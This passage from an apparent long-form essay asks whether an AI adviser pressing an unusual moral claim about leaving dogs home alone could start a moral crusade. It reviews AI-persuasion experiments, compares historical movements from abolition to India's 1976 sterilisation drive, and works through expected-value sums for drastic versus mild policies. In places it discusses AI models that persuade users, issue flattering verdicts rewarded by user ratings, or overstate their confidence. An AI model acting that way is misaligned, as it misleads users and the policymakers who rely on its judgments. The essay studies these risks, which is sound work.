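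Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a user taking on values that were not their own, though they could have detected one only if the user had expressed regret in the same conversation. Users also rated conversations with these and similar problems more favorably than average, so a developer that trains its models on user ratings could make such verdicts more common. But most of the verdicts were about people in the user's own life, and asking an AI to judge a boyfriend is different from accepting its view of a practice that nobody in the user's life has questioned.

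An AI that isn't trying to persuade may have no effect. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, about 150 of whom served as human advisers. The others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They gave the charity an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another participant and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences could easily be due to chance. They still rated ChatGPT much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, who had written far less.

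When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to the charity in all 20 tries. In conversation, when it named a sum for the charity, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers did. It adapted to the person it was talking to. So a model may state an unusual moral view when asked directly and still not press it on its users, and the dog adviser would have to be unusually persistent to move opinion.

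### From private opinion to a movement

A moral crusade also needs people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models ask them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on the petition's website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with people who had discussed something neutral.

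The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue changed their opinions most, but in the second experiment it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the smallest increase among eight methods. A mixture of all the methods raised signing by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already supported it.

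An adviser could therefore help build a movement without converting many people, by finding those who already agree and getting them to act. The Anti-Saloon League gained its power in a similar way, by organising people's votes without trying to change their drinking habits.

But these actions were easy, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in the conversations. Signing a petition takes a minute or two, while the League campaigned for years to get its amendment, and the government then had to pay agents to enforce it. Other results suggest that a change of opinion often doesn't lead to public action. Costello and colleagues found that people whom an AI had made more confident in a conspiracy theory were hardly more willing to post in support of it. In the Hong Kong experiment, the chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer, and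 a campaign for a new law usually depends on people wanting punishment.

A moral crusade doesn't always need mass opinion behind it. Eugenicists got sterilisation laws with the help of experts and legislators, and therapists, police and prosecutors helped put people in prison during the satanic abuse panic. An AI adviser that persuaded a few hundred people in such positions might have more effect than one that slightly shifted the whole public. Sharma and colleagues note that some British members of parliament already seem to use AI to help write speeches. None of these experiments tested persuasion on legislators or prosecutors, who may have stronger opinions than the public and more reason to check what they hear.

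### How far the dog adviser could get

The experiments on moral judgment are closest in subject to the dog case, but they used wrongs that people already recognised, or dilemmas in which someone must die. Participants never heard that something they did every weekday was seriously wrong. Such a claim might persuade more easily, because few people have an answer ready, or less easily, because accepting it would mean giving up their dog or their job. The experiment on basic income is the best guide to how often users would hear the claim. The dog adviser states its view openly and can argue at length, so each conversation would probably have more effect than a hidden remark, but it can make the claim only when someone mentions dogs or commuting.

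Suppose that one in twenty of the adviser's hundred million users has a full conversation with it about the subject, and that it persuades one in five of them. It has then convinced a million people, or 1 per cent of its users. That is far below the share of copiers that could decide a vote, and a national poll might miss it. But a million people who feel strongly could fill newspapers with confessions and put pressure on a legislator. The claim could then spread among people who had never discussed it with the adviser.

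An AI adviser could plausibly start a crusade, or speed up one that already has supporters. There is much less evidence that it could persuade a whole population by conversation alone. A crusade has to win over opponents, and even the open debate on basic income moved opponents towards the policy by only 0.22 standard deviations, while it moved supporters against it by 0.42. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the difference may be specific to basic income.

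### Measuring the shift

Comparing the current views of the adviser's users and non-users would show little about its influence, because people who choose to use it may already have different views. A survey from before the adviser raised the subject would help by showing how much each group had changed. If both had changed equally, newspapers or neighbours would be a likelier cause than conversations with the adviser, although the adviser might also have influenced what newspapers and neighbours said.

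The developer could get a better answer by having the adviser raise the concern with only a random half of its users for the first few months. Any later difference in opinion between the halves would be due to the adviser. The developer would have to start measuring early, before users in one half had persuaded their friends in the other. Outsiders can't run that experiment, but they can send the adviser the same questions every month and record when its answers change. Velez and colleagues recommend such audits, because even hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes.

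Owners can measure the effect on themselves more simply. Before asking the adviser about dogs, an owner can write down how wrong they think it is to leave one alone all day, from 1 to 9, and why. They should argue back during the conversation, as they would with a neighbour, then write down a new rating and reconsider it after two weeks. If it has gone from 2 to 6, the owner should try to say what they learned. If it was a fact about dogs or an argument, they can check it. If all they remember is how sure the adviser sounded, they have no good reason for the change.

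## Try the checks on movements that were right

All the checks so far come from crusades that failed. A judge who rejected every new moral claim would have been right about those crusades, but would also have opposed the abolitionists. The dog owner needs to know what result the checks would have given for a claim that was right, using only what people knew at the time.

Two good test cases are the British campaign against the slave trade, from 1787 to 1807, and the recognition of physical child abuse after a paper on the "battered child" appeared in 1962.

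### The campaign against the slave trade

In May 1787 twelve men, most of them Quakers, founded a society in London to end the British trade in enslaved Africans. They left slavery itself for later, and many of their supporters expected it to die out once the trade stopped. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), nobody at the time could have predicted how fast the movement would spread. Within a few years abolitionists had flooded the country with pamphlets, poems and sermons, and people of every class were refusing to buy slave-grown sugar.

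Thomas Clarkson, the society's chief investigator, toured Britain collecting evidence and organising petitions. He used the crew lists of slave ships to show that sailors died in great numbers in a trade its defenders called a training ground for the navy. The campaign's best-known image was a plan of the slave ship Brookes. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* describes a leaflet of 1788 that showed 295 people packed into the hold, just under one per ton. The ship had carried 609 on an earlier voyage.

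UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament* records that planters, merchants and ship owners fought back with their own petitions. A Commons committee heard witnesses in 1790 and 1791, and the House then rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88. In 1792, after hundreds of thousands of people had signed new petitions, the Commons voted to end the trade by 1 January 1796. The House of Lords delayed the question to examine witnesses itself. Then the French Revolution set off a conservative backlash, and Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807. Between January 1796 and the ban, British ships carried several hundred thousand more people across the Atlantic.

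The 1792 debate also produced one of the campaign's most disputed stories. On 2 April William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in the Commons, accused John Kimber, captain of the Bristol ship Recovery, of flogging a fifteen-year-old African girl to death. According to *Murder on the Middle Passage* (2020), the accusation spread quickly through the British and Irish newspapers and reached America. According to Discovering Bristol's *The Kimber case*, the girl had refused to eat, and the ship's surgeon, Thomas Dowling, said that Kimber had hung her up by the ankles and whipped her.

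A jury acquitted Kimber in June after a trial of less than five hours. The defence argued that the girl had died of natural causes, and that Dowling and the third mate had made up the story because they had quarrelled with their captain. The authorities charged both witnesses with perjury. Wilberforce still believed that Kimber was guilty and that the judge had favoured him.

### The battered child

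In 1946 the American radiologist John Caffey reported that some infants with bleeding around the brain also had broken limbs. He thought injuries had caused the fractures, but he said it was unclear how the injuries had happened. For the next sixteen years, good hospitals kept misdiagnosing such children.

The paediatrician C. Henry Kempe and his colleagues named the cause in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1962. In their survey, 71 hospitals reported 302 suspected cases in one year (summarised in Hektoen International, 2022). Most of the children were under three; 33 had died and 85 had permanent brain injuries. District attorneys reported another 447 cases.

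Kempe's main evidence came from X-rays, which didn't depend on what anybody said. An X-ray can show that a child's fractures are at different stages of healing. Those fractures happened at different times, so a parent's story about one fall can't explain them all. Kempe told doctors to suspect battering when the parents' account did not fit the injuries.

That same year he urged a meeting of the US Children's Bureau to support laws requiring doctors to report suspected abuse. Four states passed such laws in 1963, and by 1967 every state had one. Help for the children came more slowly. Vincent De Francis, another early leader of the movement, complained in 1967 that no state or community had a protective service large enough to handle the reported cases. Helfer (1985), in *Pediatric Understanding of Child Abuse and Neglect*, remarks with some puzzlement that the American Medical Association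 held its first meeting devoted to child abuse in 1984.

### What they shared with the failed crusades

Someone who distrusted the prohibitionists for their zeal would have distrusted these campaigners too. Kempe later wrote that he chose the phrase "battered child", knowing it was provocative, after ten years of using milder terms that few people noticed. Wilberforce accused a man of murder by name before any court had heard the evidence, much as the police in Manhattan Beach named Ray Buckey in a letter to 200 families.

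The abolitionists had strong religious support. In 1774 the Methodist leader John Wesley told captains, merchants and slave owners to repent or risk the wrath of God (Open University, *Wilberforce and slavery*). But slavery also had religious support. Some Protestants defended it "ever more idealistically" while others attacked it, according to Ryrie (2015) in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*. Kempe's movement was mainly medical, so a true discovery doesn't need religious backing, and abolitionism shows that such backing isn't a sign of a false one.

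Both movements also made wrong or unsupported claims. Abolitionists were wrong that slavery would die out after 1807, and Parliament had to pass another act in 1833. When Kempe's paper appeared, the journal speculated that battering might be more serious than leukaemia, cystic fibrosis and muscular dystrophy combined, according to Colorado Mesa University's *History of Child Abuse in America*. The survey couldn't establish this, because nobody knew what share of cases the hospitals had recognised. Kempe's list of warning signs included sudden death and poor weight gain, which often have innocent causes. Some doctors later held that any injury to a child under two must count as battering unless it happened in a road accident.

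Respectable people opposed or ignored both movements. *The Breakthrough 1787–92* cites a 1788 letter to a London newspaper claiming that 4,580 gentlemen had signed a petition against abolition. The opposition to Kempe was less organised, but many doctors found it hard to believe that parents would abuse their children.

The campaigners against satanic abuse who later invoked Kempe's success drew the wrong lesson from it. His youngest patients couldn't describe what had happened to them. He had compared what adults said with physical evidence, and in the satanic cases there was no physical evidence of a cult.

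### Anderson's account of abolition

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson looks at who took part in a moral dispute as well as at the evidence. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she asks how we can tell whether a moral change is progress without assuming the answer we already prefer. She proposes judging the process that produced the change.

She applied this idea to abolition in a 2014 lecture, which the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarises. The lecture opens with John Newton, who captained slave ships, became a priest and wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". Newton was deeply religious and had no scruples about the slave trade while he worked in it. He publicly confessed his part in 1788, after a movement had begun to challenge the trade.

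Anderson's account of how such a change happens has four steps:

1. People with unaccountable power over others confuse what they want with what is right. They bend the facts or the principles to suit themselves, often without noticing.
2. Discussion among the powerful doesn't correct this, because they share the bias.
3. The people who bear the harm know things that the powerful don't. When they resist in ways that the powerful can't ignore, they force them to respond to reasons.
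4. Society tries a different arrangement, which Anderson calls an experiment in living, and finds out whether everyone can accept the results.

Anderson's main example of biased reasoning is Condorcet, who proved the theorem about majorities and also opposed slavery. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast interview, she compares his positions on women's rights and slavery. Condorcet thought women should have equal rights at once because denying them equality violated their rights. He accepted that slavery violated the slaves' rights too, but proposed to free them over decades. Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, adds that he imagined freed slaves forming mobs and taking revenge, and thought their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly.

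Slaves' actions could correct such errors. American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were happier than northern factory workers. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south in large numbers to become slaves. This is good evidence because we would expect the opposite if the slaveholders had been right.

An experiment in living can mislead people when only the powerful interpret it. After emancipation, many white observers took shorter working hours and lower output as signs that freed people couldn't handle freedom. The freed people were resting, looking after their families and growing their own food. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that people are more likely to correct their biases when everyone affected can help set up and interpret such experiments.

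Tam objects that the British campaign doesn't fit this account. Most of those who ran it, signed its petitions and gave up sugar were white Britons. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano wrote and campaigned against slavery, but they were a small minority, and those still in the colonies could take no direct part. Tam also argues that the British public had long known slavery was wrong but accepted the trade as necessary for national prosperity. In her view, abolitionists succeeded by persuading Britons that the trade dishonoured their country.

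Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that studies past movements for lessons about helping animals, agrees that enslaved people had a limited role in the British movement before 1807. It adds that opponents of abolition mentioned slave uprisings far more often than supporters did, so resistance could also give the powerful an argument for keeping their power. But Tam acknowledges that some British campaigners had changed their minds after witnessing resistance on ships or in the colonies, and that many of their arguments came from meetings with former slaves.

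Tam's criticism weakens Anderson's explanation of why Parliament acted more than it weakens her advice about whom to believe. A reader in 1789 could learn from Equiano's account of his own life even if Equiano played only a small part in the movement. But an appeal to national honour is not evidence that a claim is true, and eugenicists could make one just as easily.

Anderson's account has two other weaknesses as a check. In the interview, she says that when hundreds of thousands of people organise against an institution, this is very strong evidence that it is unacceptable, but the prohibitionists had such numbers too. Many of them were women who couldn't vote and were protesting against harm they bore themselves, which is the kind of challenge that Anderson thinks corrects bias. The other weakness is that some victims, such as battered infants and dogs, can't protest, so they depend on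 other people to speak for them, who may be wrong.

### Who got a hearing

To use Anderson's idea as a check, a judge should listen both to the people who supposedly suffer the wrong and to those the remedy would burden.

Eugenicists hardly listened to the people they wanted to sterilise. Carrie Buck had a lawyer in the case that went to the Supreme Court, but he was a former board member of the institution that wanted to operate on her, and he called no witnesses.

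In the satanic abuse cases, the accused could defend themselves in court, though often only after years of publicity or months in jail. The children were heard less fairly, because campaigners who claimed to be listening to them refused to accept their first answers.

Prohibition is different, because both sides were heard. Drinkers could vote, brewers had money and newspapers, and the wives of drunkards had a national organisation. The defenders of the slave trade also had ample opportunity to speak over twenty years. A few former slaves spoke too, though with much less power. Accused parents could explain a child's injuries to the doctor, but the infants couldn't say what had happened.

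### Scoring the five movements

The table scores each movement as a careful judge might have in the year shown. The first four rows are features that often make people suspicious, and the other six are checks. A question mark means an informed person could reasonably dispute the entry.

| | Slave trade, 1792 | Battered child, 1963 | Eugenics, 1925 | Prohibition, 1918 | Satanic abuse, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
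| Zeal and shocking stories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some false or unproven claims | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong religious backing | Yes | No | Mixed | Yes | Some? |
| Respectable opponents | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Few? |
| Remedy suited the claimed harm | Yes | Partly? | No | No? | Yes |
| Central facts held up | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Evidence came from a reliable method | Yes? | Yes | No | Yes? | No? |
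| Moral principle was sound | Yes | Yes | No? | Disputed | Yes |
| People judged independently | Yes? | Yes? | No | Yes? | No |
| People with most at stake got a hearing | Partly? | No | No | Yes | No? |

The first four rows don't help tell the groups apart. If anything, the satanic abuse panic had the fewest respectable opponents at its height.

The checks on facts, methods and independence do better, because both movements that were right pass them while eugenics and the satanic abuse panic fail. But Prohibition passes all three, and only the check on the remedy counts clearly against it. Anyone who checked both the facts and the remedy would therefore have had a reason to resist each failed crusade. The check on the principle is still needed for the eugenicists who didn't rely on the false genetics. Anderson's check, in the last row, does worst, since Prohibition passes it more easily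 than either of the movements that were right does.

The result also depends heavily on whether the judge checks the central claim or every claim. Even if Kimber was innocent, the case against the slave trade hardly changes, because the trade's defenders didn't deny that traders chained people up, shipped them across an ocean and sold them. Tam notes that the defenders mostly avoided the moral question and talked about Britain's economic interests. In the McMartin case, very little would have remained without the children's interviews.

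### How the checks could have delayed a true discovery

A good check can delay a true discovery if someone applies it too strictly. Someone who waited for the experts to agree about battered children would have waited from Caffey's report in 1946 until at least 1962. Captains, merchants and planters had the most direct experience of the slave trade, so deferring to them would have meant siding with the trade.

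A strict rule about testimony would have hurt the abolitionists badly in June 1792, when a jury rejected the word of two of their witnesses. Sailors who testified against their captains had often quarrelled with them, and enslaved people had almost no chance to testify, so a judge who listened only to witnesses without a grudge might have heard only the defence.

Counting independent judgments works poorly at the start of any discovery, because few people have judged the matter yet. A count in 1787 would have shown a small number of Quakers, clergymen and writers opposed to the slave trade, and a public that mostly put up with it. The moral principle might also have failed an early test. In 1962 many people felt strongly that outsiders should not interfere between parents and children, and they could have rejected Kempe's proposals on that ground.

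The check on the remedy carries a similar risk. De Francis was right that the reporting laws had outpaced the services for abused children. But a legislator who refused to pass any reporting law until those services existed would still have been waiting in 1967. The House of Lords had a reasonable excuse for delay in 1792, when it said it wanted to hear the witnesses. More evidence is usually worth having, but people were suffering in the ships' holds while the Lords gathered it.

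### What one pass is worth

A judge can treat each check as evidence that changes how likely the claim is to be right. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20 per cent of new moral claims are right, and that a check passes 80 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones.

Out of 1,000 claims, 200 are right and 800 are wrong. The check passes 160 of the right ones and 240 of the wrong ones, so a claim that passes has a 40 per cent chance (160 in 400) of being right. That is double the 20 per cent chance it had before the check, but the claim is still more likely to be wrong than right.

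A second check that is just as accurate as the first and independent of it would pass 128 of the 160 right claims and 72 of the 240 wrong ones. A claim that passes both checks therefore has a 64 per cent chance of being right (128 in 200). A claim that passes only one has a 16 per cent chance, slightly below its starting probability.

Requiring two passes also makes the judge reject more of the right claims, 72 of the 200, up from 40 with a single check. If claims had to pass five such checks, the judge would reject about two-thirds of the right ones. It makes more sense to let a failure lower the probability that a claim is right than to treat it as a veto.

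Passing the second check is weaker evidence when the two checks are correlated. Suppose the second check repeats the first result half the time, because both rely on the same study, and otherwise works independently. It then passes 144 of the 160 right claims and 156 of the 240 wrong ones, so the probability that a claim passing both checks is right rises only from 40 to 48 per cent. If the second check always repeated the first, the probability would stay at 40 per cent.

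The checks in the table are correlated in this way. The entries for facts and methods agree in all five movements, because a movement that relies on a bad method will usually get its facts wrong. If an owner reads the adviser's best study on lonely dogs and finds that its facts hold up and its method was sound, those two passes are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be. A camera at home would come closer to an independent check, much as the X-rays did for Kempe.

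### Hand-picked cases and hindsight

Five movements are far too few to show how accurate any check is. A judge who tossed a coin for each movement would have a one in eight chance of passing both of the right ones and at most one of the three failures.

The cases are also hand-picked. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* calls abolition the favourite example of philosophers who write about moral progress, because hardly anyone disputes that it was progress. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown points out that slavery existed in many civilisations, but only one lasting movement against it arose, which then spread to the rest of the world. That movement may have had advantages that most true moral claims lack.

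The table also leaves out cases that nobody can identify. Some true moral claims must have failed to win support, and we still don't know they were true. There may also be fads that became so widely accepted that we now count them as progress. If these cases would score differently from those in the table, the table makes the checks look better than they are.

The failed crusades are an especially weak test of the checks, because the checks were drawn from them. If someone designs a check on expert claims by studying eugenics, we should expect eugenics to fail it. The two movements that were right are a fairer test, although anyone who chooses examples today already knows how they turned out.

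That knowledge affects the scoring too. We readily believe Wilberforce when he blames Kimber's acquittal on a biased judge, because we know he was right about the trade. A prosecutor in the McMartin case could have said the same about the jury in 1990. The "No?" for the satanic testimony draws on experiments from 1998, though a judge in 1985 could have noticed that nobody had found any tunnels. The mark against Prohibition's remedy is the only mark that clearly separates it from the movements that were right, and it would have been much harder to give before the bootleggers appeared.

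Researchers could reduce hindsight bias by removing names and dates from descriptions of old campaigns, including obscure ones, and asking people to score the campaigns before telling them what happened. A model trained only on text from before a certain date, such as Talkie, could also score the moral claims of 1930 with little knowledge of how they turned out, though its prejudices would affect the scores.

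## Choose a response that does limited harm if the claim is false

A claim that has passed every check can still be wrong, so the dog owner has to decide what to do while some doubt remains. The owner could pay someone to visit the dog at midday, or could support the bill that would take dogs away from people with jobs. If the adviser is wrong, the visits would waste some money, but the bill would needlessly take dogs from millions of households.

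Governments that adopted coercive population control chose a drastic response. They acted on a forecast of famine that turned out to be wrong, and they subjected people to permanent sterilization.

### What Ehrlich predicted

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford butterfly biologist, published *The Population Bomb* in 1968. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, he and his wife Anne wrote the first draft in about three weeks. They wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The book sold millions of copies after Ehrlich appeared on the Tonight Show in 1970.

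By the 1980s the world was gaining about 80 million people a year, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Family planning gone awry* notes, but Ehrlich was wrong about what would follow. Famines killed four to five million people in the 1970s, mostly because of war. Since 1968 the world's population has more than doubled, while the share of people who go hungry has fallen from about one in four to one in ten as farmers adopted better seeds, fertiliser and irrigation.

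In 1970 Ehrlich told CBS News that "the end" would come within 15 years, but he later complained that critics had treated his scenarios as predictions. He also called the fall in hunger a temporary reprieve.

The book's most famous scene, a taxi ride through a packed Delhi slum in 1966, should also have made readers cautious. The ride gave Ehrlich "the feel of overpopulation", but Delhi then had about 2.8 million people, while Paris had about 8 million. Sunita Narain, who heads an environmental think tank in Delhi, told Smithsonian magazine that the city was growing mainly because migrants came to look for factory work. The poverty and crowding Ehrlich saw were real, but they were weak evidence about birth rates.

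### Pressure from abroad and plans at home

Scott Alexander writes in *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* (Astral Codex Ten) that President Lyndon Johnson, whom he counts among Ehrlich's supporters, made American aid conditional on India sterilising large numbers of people. Johnson certainly wanted conditions on food aid. In February 1966 he told his agriculture secretary that no agreement with India would be one-sided (Miller Center, *No "One-Way Deal"*). He was also annoyed by India's criticism of the Vietnam War. But that conversation took place two years before Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* came out, so the book can't have given him the idea.

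The World Bank helped too, giving India $66 million for its sterilisation programmes between 1972 and 1980, according to *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026). The bank's president, Robert McNamara, said India was moving "at long last" to deal with its population problem.

Foreigners supplied money and approval for a policy that some Indian politicians already favoured for their own reasons. The cabinet first considered compulsory sterilisation for parents of more than three children in 1967, and Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package* points out that coercion began several years before the Emergency. In *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, the historian Rebecca Williams (2014) connects the later drive to the government's campaign against poverty.

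### Quotas and penalties

In June 1975 a court convicted India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, of electoral malpractice. She declared a state of emergency, jailed opposition leaders, censored the press and banned strikes. The mass sterilisation drive began in April 1976, and Gandhi's son Sanjay toured the districts to press officials for results.

The central government gave each state a sterilisation quota, and the states passed quotas on to teachers, policemen and even train conductors. Officials could withhold employees' pay until they had the operation or brought in enough other people. In *Fatal Misconception*, quoted in Bet On It's *India, 1977*, the historian Matthew Connelly writes that people also had to accept sterilisation to get irrigation water, ration cards, rickshaw licences or medical care. Police picked up poor men at railway stations and bus stops.

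Connelly counts 6.2 million vasectomies and 2.05 million operations on women in one year. The official inquiry's total is slightly lower, partly because one state's figures stop a month early. The inquiry's table, reproduced in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025), lists 8,132,209 sterilisations in 1976–77, up from 2,624,755 the year before and against a target of 4,255,500. Nobody knows how many of these people freely agreed. The inquiry received 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people, and reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations.

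Haryana carried out more than four times its quota of operations and Delhi nearly five times, while Kerala, in the far south, fell short. *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use* (Sur, 2021) cites a calculation that a state's distance from Delhi accounts for two-thirds of the variation, and finds no link between that distance and earlier population growth. So the number of operations in a state seems to have depended more on Sanjay Gandhi's influence there than on how fast its population was growing.

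Indira Gandhi called an election for March 1977, expecting to win. Newspapers could finally report the abuses, and her party lost 141 of the 142 seats in the states where sterilisations had risen most.

### What the drive achieved

The drive may not even have lowered the birth rate. Singh and Vincent compared districts where sterilisation rose sharply in 1976 with districts where it rose less, and found no evidence that the additional coercion reduced fertility. Their method can't detect a fall that all districts shared. But the result is plausible, because officials with quotas to fill had no reason to care whether the men they sterilised would otherwise have had more children.

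Singh and Vincent did find lasting harm. In the decades that followed, murders rose by about 17 per cent and reported rapes by 33 per cent in the high-coercion districts, relative to the others. Better reporting may explain some of the increase in rapes, but it is less likely to explain the increase in murders. They suspect that humiliation and trauma changed how men behaved, and that sons learned from their fathers, though they couldn't observe this directly.

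Many Indians stopped trusting public doctors, who had carried out the operations. Today 44.2 per cent of households use public health care, and Sur estimates that an average increase in sterilisations during the drive lowers that share by about 18.6 percentage points. People in the worst-hit states have more confidence in private practitioners, most of whom have no medical qualifications. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) also links the drive to lower vaccination.

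Supporters of family planning also had reason to regret the Emergency. The World Bank economist Ravi Gulhati wrote in *India's Population Policy* that the programme "suffered a major setback" during that period. Men in particular turned away from sterilisation, and women now undergo 93 per cent of the operations, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

### From targets to choice

Other governments also put numbers ahead of consent. In Egypt, Pakistan and South Korea, health workers' pay depended on how many contraceptive coils they inserted. According to Smithsonian magazine, China's one-child policy, which lasted until 2015, led to millions of forced sterilisations and perhaps 100 million coerced abortions.

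In 1994, 179 governments met in Cairo for a United Nations conference on population. They agreed that states should offer people contraception, health care and information and let them decide, and should not impose targets or quotas on family planning workers. The conference also emphasized girls' education. By then the predicted famines had not happened, birth rates had fallen in several countries that used little force, and women's health groups had spent years documenting abuses and lobbying delegates.

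In 1968, the year of Ehrlich's book, a United Nations conference in Tehran had already declared that parents have a right to decide how many children to have. Not every government followed this principle, even after Cairo. India officially dropped its national targets in 1996, but Gulf News' *A population control policy stuck in the past* reports that they survived as "expected levels of achievement", and that more than a dozen women died after a later sterilisation camp in Chhattisgarh.

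India's fertility eventually fell, from 3.4 children per woman in the 1990s to 2.2 in 2016. *India: The Emergency and the Politics of Mass Sterilization* credits sterilisation, while Gulf News mainly credits social and economic progress. Even if sterilisation deserves much of the credit, most of this decline came long after the Emergency, so it doesn't show that force was necessary.

### Why the disgrace of eugenics did not prevent it

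By 1976 the Nazis had made eugenics notorious, yet respectable people supported mass sterilisation again. Alexander explores this in an invented dialogue, in which a character called Adraste thinks eugenics went so badly that people should avoid even its milder forms. She bets that she would oppose any other idea with the same record, and Alexander replies that she would lose. He estimates that Francis Galton's ideas led, without his consent, to several hundred thousand forced sterilisations, while Ehrlich's led to several million with his full support. University College London took Galton's name off a building in 2020, but Ehrlich received some of the highest honours in science.

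Alexander concludes that society cares little about forced sterilisation when eugenics isn't involved. The tributes to Ehrlich after his death in March 2026 give this some support. Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) praises his "strong moral compass" and does not mention the sterilisations in India.

The comparison overstates Ehrlich's part, since India's cabinet and Johnson were already pursuing population control before he published. Smithsonian magazine adds that he never advocated the programme's brutality and discrimination. That is a weak defence, because he had proposed sterilising every Indian father of three or more children and had called this "coercion in a good cause".

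Adraste objects that environmentalism also gave people clean water and protected forests, so it is fair to judge the movement by more than its worst act. Another character, Beroe, answers that eugenics can be divided in the same way, into forced surgery and harmless practices such as voluntary genetic screening. Both arguments support judging each remedy separately, which is harder when a movement's name is taboo.

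The question also assumes that people had rejected eugenics, but many had rejected only the race science. Sterilisation laws outlasted the Nazis in several countries, and Connelly treats India's sterilisation camps as a culmination of eugenics. Population controllers spoke of famine and poverty instead of bad genes, so someone who had learned only that the genetics was false had no reason to object. A reader of Astral Codex Ten concluded that common-sense morality is usually correct. That lesson would have helped here, but in many societies common-sense morality also allowed slavery. A rule about what governments may do to people's bodies would have covered both eugenics and population control.

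### Weighing a ban against a pilot

The choice between a drastic response and a mild one depends on how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose a legislator has two options for the dogs. A coercive ban gains 100 units of benefit if the claim is true and loses 100 if it is false. A voluntary pilot, such as free midday visits in one city, gains 40 if the claim is true and loses 5 if it is false. The numbers are invented. The expected value of each option is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

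At 30 per cent confidence, the ban is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100, or −40. The pilot is worth 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 5, or 8.5.

| Confidence that the claim is true | Ban | Pilot | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −80 | −0.5 | Do nothing |
| 30% | −40 | 8.5 | Pilot |
| 61% | about 22 | about 22 | Nearly equal |
| 90% | 80 | 35.5 | Ban |

If p is the probability that the claim is true, the ban is worth 200p − 100 and the pilot 45p − 5. The ban is better than the pilot only when p is above 95/155, or about 61 per cent. The pilot is better than doing nothing when p is above 11 per cent.

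Suppose the evidence justifies 30 per cent confidence but the adviser reports 90. A legislator who believes the adviser will choose the ban and expect a gain of 80 units, when the true expectation is a loss of 40. The adviser's overconfidence is enough to cause the wrong choice, even if it is right about everything else concerning dogs. Excessive doubt can do similar damage. If the evidence justifies 90 per cent confidence and the adviser reports 30, the legislator will choose the pilot and give up 44.5 units of expected benefit.

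The table also assumes a single choice. Suppose instead that the pilot reveals whether the claim is true, and that the legislator can then pass the ban, for a total gain of 90 after losing 10 units to the delay. Starting with the pilot is now worth 95p − 5, and an immediate ban is better only above about 90 per cent confidence. Real pilots give less certain answers, and delay can reduce the gain by far more than 10 units, so the true threshold could be much lower. But a small first step is worthwhile largely because it gives the legislator a chance to learn before doing more.

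### Limits that hold however sure anyone is

Calculating expected values does not protect against someone who is badly overconfident. Ehrlich appeared to have very little doubt, and with a probability of 95 per cent the calculation would have favoured going ahead. So some protections should apply whatever probability anyone uses in the calculation.

Consent is the most obvious safeguard. A man who agrees to a vasectomy because his family will otherwise lose its ration card has not consented in any useful sense. People also need to know what they are agreeing to. Sur quotes a survey from the period that found health workers quietly told hesitant people the operation could be reversed. Adraste would go further and forbid paying poor people to undergo sterilisation, because desperation can make their choice look freer than it is.

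But a rule against all coercion would forbid taxes, quarantine and the police. Alexander's character Coria argues that if governments may quarantine people for the public good, they may sometimes sterilise them too. Alexander rejects her conclusion but admits he finds it hard to say where the line should be. One way to draw it is by how severe and permanent the harm is. A quarantine ends and the state can repay a fine, but the men sterilised in 1976 could not regain their fertility. A government can keep ordinary coercive powers and still accept a firm rule never to operate on people by force or make food or medical care depend on surgery.

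Within those limits, it helps to choose measures that are easy to undo. Subsidised dog visits can end next month, but repealing a ban on dog ownership would not bring back a dog that a crowded shelter had put down. Trying a measure in one place first also limits the damage and provides a comparison, as long as people can refuse to take part. Even a local trial of forced surgery would mean operating on people against their will.

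An end date makes supporters justify the policy again when they know more. India's drive had no end date, and it stopped because of an election that the government could have put off.

The government should also state beforehand what result would make it stop. India judged its drive by the number of operations, so reaching 191 per cent of the target counted as a success whatever happened to the birth rate. For the dogs, the organisers of a one-year pilot could set up cameras in two similar groups of homes and offer midday visits to one group. They could announce beforehand that the visits will end unless the visited dogs show less distress than the others.

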